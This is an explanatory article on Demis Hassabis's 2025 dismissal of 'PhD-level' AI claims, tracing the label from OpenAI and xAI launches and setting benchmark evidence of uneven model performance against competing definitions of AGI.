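# Demis Hassabis's rejection of "PhD-level intelligence" claims for AI models (2025)

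## What did Hassabis say, and which claims was he rejecting?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to form Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. Hassabis was its chief executive in 2025 and gave up that title on 5 August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, which he discusses in Hassabis and Manyika (2026).

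In an interview at the All-In Summit in September 2025, Hassabis said it was nonsense to call current AI models "PhD intelligences". The technology and business podcast All-In, which runs the conference, published the interview on 12 September. People who use the label, more often in the form "PhD-level", mean that a model performs like someone with a doctorate, sometimes on one kind of task and sometimes in every subject. Much of the dispute depends on which of the two they mean.

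The remark was part of an answer about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human ability across a broad range of mental tasks. Cai, reporting on Hassabis's change of post, described it as the stage at which computers "in essence become as smart as humans". There is no agreed definition, and companies choose their own. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). For Hassabis, an AGI system must have the full range of the brain's cognitive functions.

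### The label before GPT-5

OpenAI was using the comparison more than a year before Hassabis attacked it. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth College's engineering school. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024) reported that she predicted PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" in the coming years. Digital Trends quoted her as saying that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had "maybe toddler-level intelligence", that GPT-4 was more like a smart high-schooler, and that PhD-level intelligence would come next. When the interviewer pressed her for a date, Murati answered, "A year and a half, let's say," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. The same article said that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also expected the next generation of models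 to pass the qualifying exams that doctoral students take.

Murati had qualified her claim, but a writer in The Dartmouth (2024), Dartmouth College's student newspaper, still objected to it in July. The writer argued that the phrase apparently meant a better score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions, and that audiences "just need to hear" the words to be impressed.

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) put o1 above "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models) in physics, biology and chemistry. The company had recruited people with doctorates to answer the same kind of questions, and o1 scored higher than they did. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all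 respects", only better at some of the problems a person with a doctorate should be able to solve.

The press was less careful and turned a result on science questions into a description of the models' overall intelligence. At the end of that month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) ran under the headline "Your personal Ph.D. army" and reported that both supporters and opponents of the technology expected the biggest models to have the intelligence of "a legit Ph.D. student" as soon as the following year.

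### The launches of summer 2025

By the following summer, company heads were making the broad claim themselves. In July 2025, Elon Musk of xAI launched Grok 4 and called it "better than PhD level in everything", a line the BBC quoted in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. At a press briefing the day before, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared talking to GPT-3 with talking to a high school student, and GPT-4 with a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first model that "really feels like" talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic.

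Altman used the same kind of comparison as Murati had fourteen months earlier, but rated the older models higher. GPT-3 went from toddler to high school student and GPT-4 from high school to college, though neither was a new model and nobody had retested them. The comparisons are impressions of what a conversation is like, as Altman more or less admitted by saying "feels like" at the briefing.

He was blunter on the launch livestream, where he called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything, any area you need on demand", according to the transcript at Coconote. Fox Business' *OpenAI GPT‑5 is here* has another version, "a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket". The company's written claim was much narrower. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the model, when using its reasoning mode, was comparable to or better than experts "in roughly half the cases", on tasks drawn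 from more than 40 occupations such as law, logistics and engineering. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show expertise in every area, because the model fell short of the experts on the other half of the tasks.

Altman did not say that GPT-5 was AGI. He called it a "significant step" on the way there, in Goldman's account of the briefing.

Some people doubted the PhD-level claim immediately. Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, told the BBC that such systems mimic human reasoning but do not truly have it. She also thought that AI companies, which had not managed to become very profitable, feared the bubble might burst if the hype stopped, and that the launch might therefore be "mostly marketing". Marc Cieslak, the BBC's AI correspondent, had tried GPT-5 before its release and found it closer to evolution than revolution.

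Asked about Altman's claim that GPT-5 talks like a PhD-level expert, PJ Hagerty, who promotes AI for IBM, replied, "It does not." He gave his reasons in *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, an article by Brodsky, McConnon and Hong on IBM's site. The model has read academic theses, he argued, but anyone can do that, and reading them does not supply the practical skills or "lived experience" of a person who has earned a doctorate. He added that reading all the *Twilight* novels would not make him an authority on vampires. He otherwise liked GPT-5 and thought it brought general AI closer.

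### The passage at the All-In Summit

Five weeks after the GPT-5 launch, Hassabis was on stage with David Friedberg, one of the All-In hosts. After Hassabis said that AI could not yet come up with a new hypothesis of its own, Friedberg asked him to break down what was missing. He also asked him to relate it to the view that AGI is a few years away, which Friedberg attributed to "Dario, Sam, others" (Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman). The question concerned the date of AGI, and Friedberg had not mentioned doctorates.

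Hassabis first said that today's systems lack creativity, meaning the intuitive leaps that in his view separate a great scientist from a good one. "I also think that we're lacking consistency," he said, meaning that a system should get things right across different kinds of task and however someone words the question. He then said that "some of our competitors" often describe today's systems as PhD intelligences, and responded, "I think that's a nonsense."

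The sentence is worded the same way in the edited transcript, The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), and in an automatic one, Speak AI's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age*. The automatic transcript has errors elsewhere (it has Hassabis winning "the Nobel Ai"), so the match is some evidence that the wording is accurate.

Hassabis's explanation was milder than the word "nonsense". He said the models "have some capabilities that are PhD level" but are not capable in general, and that a general intelligence ought to perform "across the board at the PhD level". He drew on everyday experience rather than a test result or a particular model, saying that chatbots still make "simple mistakes with even high school maths and simple counting" if you pose a question in a certain way. He said this should not be possible for a true AGI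 system, then discussed how far off such a system might be and what else it would need.

This concession puts Hassabis close to the more careful statements from OpenAI. "Some capabilities" is similar to Murati's "for specific tasks", and even more similar to OpenAI's caveat about the o1 result. The claim he called nonsense was the broader one about every subject. The school mistakes are evidence against that claim, since an expert in any subject should be able to do school maths. They are weaker evidence against Altman's statement about AGI, because a model can fail Hassabis's standard for AGI and still be a significant step towards it.

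Hassabis's objection also differed from Hagerty's. Hagerty thinks a doctorate involves experience that no amount of reading can supply, so his objection would hold even if GPT-5 never made an arithmetic mistake. Hassabis was complaining about errors, which engineers can in principle remove. His criticism also covered his own company, since he said that "we" are lacking consistency and spoke of today's chatbots in general, which include Gemini. His disagreement with competitors was about how they describe their models.

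Hassabis did not say which competitors he meant. Futurism set his remark against Altman's livestream line, Analytics India Magazine pointed out that it came after OpenAI had called GPT-5 PhD-level, and Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD level AI as nonsense* referred to "rivals". OpenAI is the natural guess, because its launch was recent and very public, it had been using the label since 2024, and Friedberg had just said "Sam". But Hassabis used the plural, and Musk's boast that Grok was "better than PhD level in everything" went further than Altman's. Futurism also had Hassabis pointing out that AI is prone to hallucinations (making up answers), but he did not mention them in the passage, where he spoke of mistakes in maths and counting.

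### Where "jagged" comes from

In his September answer to Friedberg, Hassabis described "jagged intelligence", meaning very strong performance on some tasks together with failure on others that people find easy, but he did not use the term. He used it in other interviews that year, though he did not coin it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had used "jagged intelligence" in a July 2024 post on X to describe models that solve hard problems and stumble on silly ones.

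Hassabis was already criticizing AI systems as inconsistent before GPT-5 launched, so the criticism cannot have started as a reply to Altman's launch. In July 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he answered that a true AGI would not be "kind of a jagged intelligence", very good at some things and badly flawed at others, as today's systems are. "They're not consistent," he said. Hassabis had also made a school comparison of his own earlier in the conversation, when he suggested that Veo 3, Google's video generator, might understand physics the way a human child does, as opposed to a PhD student who can unpack the equations.

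The next interview came out on 11 August, four days after the GPT-5 launch, on Google's own developer podcast. The episode listing, Google AI: Release Notes' *Demis Hassabis on shipping momentum, better evals and world models* (2025), has a chapter that the producers titled "Jagged intelligence". In the clips transcribed by Gallardo, in *Demis Hassabis en el podcast Release Notes*, Hassabis describes the pattern without using the word "jagged". He says the models make simple mistakes in school maths, logic problems and games "if they're posed in a certain way", nearly the phrase he would use on stage a month later. The mention of games was new, and so was a complaint about tests. Hassabis wanted to move from "school exam type things" to contests such as Game Arena, a site where models play each other, starting with chess. Each game there is different because the two players create it.

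Hassabis gave his fullest account on 16 December, on Google DeepMind's podcast. The presenter, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked why models that win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad also make basic mistakes in high school maths. According to the transcript at Versolexis, Hassabis replied that "sometimes people call it 'jagged intelligences'", and said the systems are "maybe even like PhD level" at certain things and "not even high school level" at others. He had called the PhD-level label nonsense three months earlier, but he was still willing to use it for part of what a model can do.

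He also gave Fry some causes for the mistakes, which he had not done at the summit. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, often whole words or pieces of words, so a model that miscounts the letters in a word may never have received them separately. Other mistakes have other causes, and Hassabis thought that engineers could fix them one at a time and then see what was left. Models also do not reliably use extra thinking time to check their work before answering, and he put progress on that at "maybe" 50 per cent. If he is right about the tokens, some of the counting errors he cited against the "PhD" label in September come from the way a model receives text, and they are weaker evidence about how well it reasons than the slips in maths and logic.

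## What does "PhD-level" measure, and how uneven are the models?

OpenAI based its claim about o1 on *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 448 science questions with four possible answers each. Rein and colleagues built it to study how people might supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, not to define what makes someone worthy of a doctorate. They therefore wanted questions that a clever person with a search engine could not answer.

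People who had a doctorate, or were working towards one, wrote the questions. A second expert in the same field answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and another expert answered the new version. Then three people with similar training in a different field tried to answer it and could use anything on the web except AI chatbots. Writers earned bonuses when the experts got a question right and the outsiders got it wrong.

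The experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear errors that they spotted afterwards. The outsiders scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have scored 25%. Companies usually report results on a harder subset, GPQA Diamond. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it.

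GPT-5 scored 85.7% on Diamond in its reasoning mode, according to OpenAI's launch post, and the more expensive GPT-5 pro scored 88.4%. The experts OpenAI had recruited a year earlier to compare with o1 scored about 70%. GPT-5 did much better than people with doctorates on this kind of question, so Hassabis was right to concede that the models have some PhD-level capabilities.

The outsiders' 34% is a problem for the broader claim that a model is PhD-level in everything. Those people also had doctorates or were close to one, and they did only slightly better than chance outside their own field. A chemist with a PhD is not PhD-level in physics, so a company making the broader claim has no group of people to compare its model with.

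Answering hard questions is also a small part of what earns someone a doctorate. A doctoral student chooses an unsolved problem, finds out what others have tried, spends years on work that may fail, and defends the result to expert examiners. In GPQA, someone else has chosen the question and listed the known answer among four options. Such a test can measure the knowledge and reasoning a student needs, but not whether the student would choose a good problem or notice, months into an experiment, that it was never going to work.

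Tests closer to research share part of this weakness, because people still choose the problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on the second batch of First Proof, a set of ten research-level maths problems. The best model got six or seven right in June 2026, and AI systems have since proved results that are far better known.

People find the "PhD-level" label persuasive because exam results reveal a lot about a human candidate. Anyone who can answer graduate questions on quantum mechanics can almost certainly count the letters in a word, so no examiner checks. We can't assume the same of a language model. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that we lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She suggests adapting the methods psychologists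 use on babies and animals. She also brings up Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' body language.

### Gold medals and miscounted letters in 2025

When Hassabis spoke in September, there was already strong evidence that AI systems could do some very hard things. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school-age mathematicians. It worked from the same written problems as the contestants, within the same time limit. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, based on grading by former medallists.

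People also collected many examples of models failing at easy tasks that summer, especially GPT-5. Kieran Healy, a sociologist at Duke University, posted a conversation in which it kept answering that "blueberry" contains three b's instead of two. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in Rennes, played chess against GPT-5 with and without its reasoning mode, and reported that it made an illegal move after the fourth move.

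Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar trouble. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed it and four other leading models altered pictures of familiar things, such as a three-stripe sports logo with a fourth stripe added, and asked them to count features like the stripes. The models answered correctly about 17% of the time on average, although they had no difficulty with the unaltered logo. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro came third of eight models in the first Game Arena tournament, which gave models three more tries after an illegal move. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated the rating of the winner, OpenAI's o3, at about 1,200, roughly that of a casual player.

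SimpleBench tests simple logic with more than 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday physical and social reasoning, including some trick questions. People with no specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, though only nine took the test. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 62% and GPT-5 about 57%.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The blueberry and chess mistakes come from people who were looking for failures, and a single conversation doesn't show how often a model fails. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was also a combination of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a switch that chose between them. Altman said the day after the launch that the switch had broken and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The version of Deep Think that won gold was also not the one customers could use. Google released a faster version in August, which reached only bronze in the company's own testing.

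So comparing the gold medal with the blueberry mistake means comparing two systems from two companies. Comparing GPT-5's scores on different tests is fairer. It scored about 15 points higher than people with doctorates on GPQA Diamond and more than 25 points lower than nine ordinary people on SimpleBench. This contrast is smaller than the anecdotes suggest, but it still supports what Hassabis said.

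### Why the models fail at easy tasks

Mistakes in counting letters have the simplest explanation, which is the tokens that Hassabis mentioned to Hannah Fry. Before the model receives any text, a separate program splits it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. "Blueberry" might become two numbers, one for "blue" and one for "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't show that the word starts with a b. The model can still learn the spelling from dictionaries and spelling lessons in its training text, but only as a fact about the token. To count the b's in "blueberry", it has to recall how each token is spelled and add up the b's.

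A model does better if it first writes the word out letter by letter, because each letter then becomes a separate token. A model that replies immediately has to give the number before writing anything down. This is one reason a reasoning mode helps.

Vo and colleagues concluded that the models were answering from memory when shown the altered logos. The models had been trained on the three-stripe version so often that they reported three stripes whatever was in the picture. Tokens do not explain this error. Models probably fail in a similar way on trick questions that change one detail of a well-known puzzle, which would fit Hassabis's remark that the mistakes depend on how you pose the question. Chess may be a related case. Training text is full of common openings, but after a few unusual moves a model has to work out where every piece stands from a list of moves.

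Training also improves some abilities much faster than others. Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code. Training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works well for competition maths and programming, where checking is quick and reliable, and less well for tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy argued that models' abilities "spike" around tasks with checkable answers and that their overall performance is jagged as a result.

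This can't be the whole explanation, because a program can check a letter count far more easily than a proof. Developers also have to think a task is worth training on, and hardly anyone buys a model to count letters. If so, a company can probably fix a particular mistake once it becomes embarrassing enough, without doing much about similar mistakes that nobody has posted yet. A useful test of easy tasks therefore needs new questions, and most of them have to stay private.

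### The hardest and easiest exams in late 2026

Models have made enormous progress on very hard academic questions since Hassabis spoke. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from specialists in many academic subjects and excludes any that the leading models of the time could already answer. The best model at its launch, o1, scored 8.3% (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*). GPT-5 reached 25.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.3% (University of Sydney, *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam*, 2026). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

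Scores did rise, but two things make the rise look larger than it was. The first scores were low partly because questions were chosen for the test because those models had failed them. Claude Fable 5.2 also had access to tools, which o1 did not.

Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do independent research. They also found that the early models were badly overconfident and tended to give wrong answers with great certainty, a serious fault that the percentage of correct answers does not reveal.

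Hassabis's own company built a test of elementary questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from social media posts mocking elementary AI mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same sort. One question, about a picture, is "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" Another is about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, and Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 432 of them are private.

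The questions come in families of four, an original and three variations. Faisal (2026) explained in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic the same. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. Kelly and colleagues define consistency this way, and their definition is close to what Hassabis was asking for at the summit.

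The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the 16-answer rule they averaged 85.8%. The most consistent model by this Google DeepMind measure was GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4%. It comes from OpenAI, the company Hassabis was probably criticizing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, nearly the same percentage as it scored on Humanity's Last Exam. The two tests have very different scoring rules, but it is hard to imagine a person with both results.

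A model can be nearly perfect on one try and much worse on several. If a model is right 97% of the time and its answers are independent of each other, the chance that it answers five variants of a question correctly is 0.97^5, or about 86%. Independence is an assumption, and the match with the 85.8% average is only illustrative, since the exam requires 16 correct answers, not five.

With 16 answers, the same assumption gives 0.97^16, or about 61%. The best models did far better than that, which suggests that they get most families right every time and repeatedly go wrong on a few. This helps anyone whose work avoids those few, but a user could check a handful of answers, find them all correct and never see the families that the model gets wrong. Rojas points out that small error rates add up when a model works through a long task by itself. If every step had an independent 97% chance of success,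 a task of 23 steps would fail more often than not.

Most of the remaining mistakes involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these mistakes than with text, perhaps because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model missed when it first processed the picture. People could provoke most of the mistakes Hassabis listed in 2025 with text alone, and models have nearly caught up with people on those. Claude Fable scored 81.9% on SimpleBench, just below the nine people, and the site's owners have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

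"Easy for people" also needs qualification. Faisal reported that at least three of four human raters had to get each original question right, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. That average doesn't show how many people would get all 16 answers right. The exam probably also makes the models look worse than they are on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it.

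## Does uneven performance show that a system is not AGI?

At the summit, Hassabis used the models' simple mistakes to reject the PhD label and also to argue that AGI had not arrived. The second argument goes like this:

1. A general intelligence performs "across the board at the PhD level".
2. Current systems reach that level only in places, and fail at some things a schoolchild can do.
3. So current systems are not AGI.

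The conclusion follows from the premises, and the test results from 2025 support the second. Most of the disagreement is about the first, which is a claim about what "AGI" should mean.

Uneven performance can make the "PhD-level" label false without showing that a system is not AGI, since a model that makes mistakes in school maths might still be AGI under a less demanding definition. A model could also answer like an expert in every subject and still fall short of AGI by Hassabis's standard, because it could not learn anything new after training or come up with its own theory.

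### What Hassabis means by AGI

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and added, "I mean all". He included the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). An older version of his definition was a little looser, requiring "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

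Hassabis said at the summit that current systems lacked consistency, original ideas and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends). He thought one or two breakthroughs were probably still needed. Two months earlier, he had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was about 50/50 whether AGI would need new ideas or only larger versions of existing methods, and that about half of Google DeepMind's resources went into new ideas. At Davos he still thought "maybe" one or two breakthroughs were missing.

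He also told Fridman that he would test for AGI by giving the system tens of thousands of mental tasks that people can do, then letting a few hundred of the world's top experts use it for a month or two. If they could not find an obvious flaw, he would be fairly confident that it was general. Fridman objected that people have obvious flaws too, himself included. This is a real difficulty for the test, because several hundred experts looking for a weakness for two months would find one in any human.

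Hassabis proposed other tests for original ideas. In the Einstein test, a system that knows only the science of 1901 must arrive at special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. In the version he gave Fridman, the cut-off was 1900 and the system also had to find general relativity. Another test is whether a system could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than find a new strategy in an existing one. He thought an AGI should manage several such feats in different fields.

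The Einstein test would be hard to run fairly. Someone has to prompt the system, and asking it to reconcile the laws of motion with those of electromagnetism would give away part of the discovery. Lorentz and Poincaré were already working on that puzzle in 1901. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1901 than companies now use to train a model.

### Uneven compared with whom?

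Nobody is PhD-level in every subject, as the outsiders' scores on GPQA showed, so Hassabis's first premise, taken literally, sets a standard that no individual meets.

Hassabis could fairly reply that a physicist who fails a chemistry exam can still count the b's in "blueberry". People are mostly ignorant of things they haven't studied, while the models of 2025 failed at tasks far simpler than others they had mastered. But this reply replaces the first premise with a different one, that a general intelligence must meet a minimum standard at everything, and that minimum has nothing to do with doctorates.

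Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Hassabis's company, develop a version of this idea in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They treat AGI as a matter of how high a system's "floor" of general capability is. They point out that people's abilities are uneven, or "jagged", too, so they compare a model with groups of people and call it jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from theirs.

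For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how much people's scores vary. The result, z = (x − μ)/σ, shows how far the model scores above or below the average person, and they limit it to between −3 and 3. Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all the tasks.

In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a maths competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. Together these results gave it a jaggedness index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, especially the puzzles, and its index was lower, at 0.91. The example only illustrates the method, since it covers just two tasks and the comparison group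 in maths was strong students.

The arithmetic shows why unevenness alone can't rule out AGI. A system that was exactly average at the puzzles and three standard deviations above the human average at maths would have the same index as Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.50, without doing worse than the average person at either. A system that was equally bad at everything would have an index of zero. How far a system falls below people at its weakest tasks is what counts against AGI, and Hassabis's examples of counting and school maths are evidence of such shortfalls.

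Another group at Google DeepMind suggests a minimum in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides human cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. AI systems would do the same tasks, under the same conditions, as a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scored below the median person on even one faculty would have a significant weakness. One that beat the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and one in the top 1% on all ten would match almost anyone.

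Hassabis's phrase "across the board at the PhD level" is closest to the top 1%, while his complaint about counting errors relates to the median. "Levels of AGI", which his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg co-wrote, does not specify which of these profiles is AGI.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, compares models with a well-educated adult. A month after the summit, it scored GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% is AGI, up from 27% for GPT-4. The scale weights ten abilities equally, so a system that could store nothing new in long-term memory could still score 90%. A high score would therefore not answer Hassabis's objection, but GPT-5's 57% supports his view of 2025 models.

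### OpenAI's definition and uneven systems

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most" economically valuable work, which allows for some failures. Few people are paid to count letters, for example, so a system that did it badly could still qualify.

Mistakes matter under this definition when they stop a system from working on its own. An accountant who is brilliant at tax law but occasionally misreads figures needs somebody to check them, and a system with the same flaw isn't highly autonomous. Morris and colleagues expect very jagged systems to work alongside people, who would handle the tasks the systems do badly. They also think uneven systems could replace workers in some sectors before AGI arrives, if the systems are reasonably competent at everything and very strong at what those jobs require.

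The charter's standard may be higher than Hassabis's in one respect. His covers mental abilities, but a great deal of paid work is physical, so a system that outperformed people at most paid work might need to be good at nursing and plumbing. The charter's standard is also hard to check. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects that anyone applying it would have to test a system on an ever-growing list of tasks.

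### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, academics in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which a reader quotes in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Hassabis says "all" rather than "almost all", and this difference accounts for much of his disagreement with them.

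Chen and his three colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and the four argue that we should judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest requires ordinary conversation, the next requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They believe that language models have reached the first two levels, and that few people ever reach the third.

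The essay counts PhD-level performance in several fields as evidence of general intelligence and does not require it in all of them. It also classes passing anything like the Einstein test as superhuman. This is a fair criticism of Hassabis, because almost everyone who has ever lived would fail that test. He can answer that he is comparing AI with what humanity's best minds have done, but most humans would then fall short of "human-level" intelligence.

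The essay is weaker on simple mistakes. It points out that people have false memories and biases and are still intelligent, which shows that a general intelligence can make errors, but not that every pattern of errors is acceptable. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, so people know roughly when to distrust their eyes. A user who has just watched a model solve an olympiad problem has no similar warning that it will miscount the stripes on a shoe.

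Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that the essay confuses success on benchmarks with general intelligence. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that others have since weakened the term. They also argue that the same answer can come from very different processes. In one experiment, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability rating, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the models stayed confident while people became more cautious.

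The strongest part of their reply is the point about new situations, which is close to Hassabis's demand for consistency. Their point about processes would also rule out his tests if taken far enough, because he too would judge a system by what it can do. They described AI mathematics as mostly a rapid search through existing techniques. That was reasonable for the minor problems they discussed, but the results later in 2026 went well beyond it.

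Some people have also raised their standard for AGI. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

Other critics found the essay's definition inconsistent. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story noted that they define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the requirement that AGI have a body as a bias towards humans, even though humans can control a body.

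### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". He argued that people think their intelligence is general because they don't notice the problems they cannot solve. His example was chess, which people play far worse than computers do. He had already called AGI "kind of a misnomer" in a Paris talk, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes.

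Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. He said a brain is general because its architecture can, in principle, learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

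LeCun answered in the paper he wrote with Goldfeder and others. They argued that even if brains could learn anything with unlimited time and memory, real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They proposed dropping AGI as a goal and judging a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, including tasks that people cannot do.

LeCun's objection does little to weaken Hassabis's argument about current systems. Even if human intelligence is specialized, a machine can still match it or fall short of it, and "general" is just a poor name for a machine that matches it. Hassabis's reply to LeCun weakens his argument more. He wrote that AI foundation models (the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini) are, like brains, approximate Turing machines, meaning that they can in principle compute anything computable. If that is enough to make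 a system general, today's models are already general, even if they count badly.

In September, then, Hassabis was talking about what a system can do now, and in December about what it could learn to do. Continual learning connects the two because it would let a model get better at something it does badly, as a person can by practising, without its developers having to train it again.

### Original ideas in 2026

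In July 2025, Hassabis told Fridman that AI systems had mostly achieved small improvements. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, had found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) because people had given it a very specific goal. He did not think any system had clearly made a big leap.

That description is out of date, and matrix multiplication is a good example. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that it can be done in about n^2.81, and researchers have since tried to find the lowest possible exponent. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled that colleagues had often been extremely confident it was 2, so the AI did more than prove what everybody already believed.

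In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total length. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to check, simplify and clarify them.

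Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) went further in one respect, because an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, and many researchers had assumed that no method could avoid exponential growth. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n.

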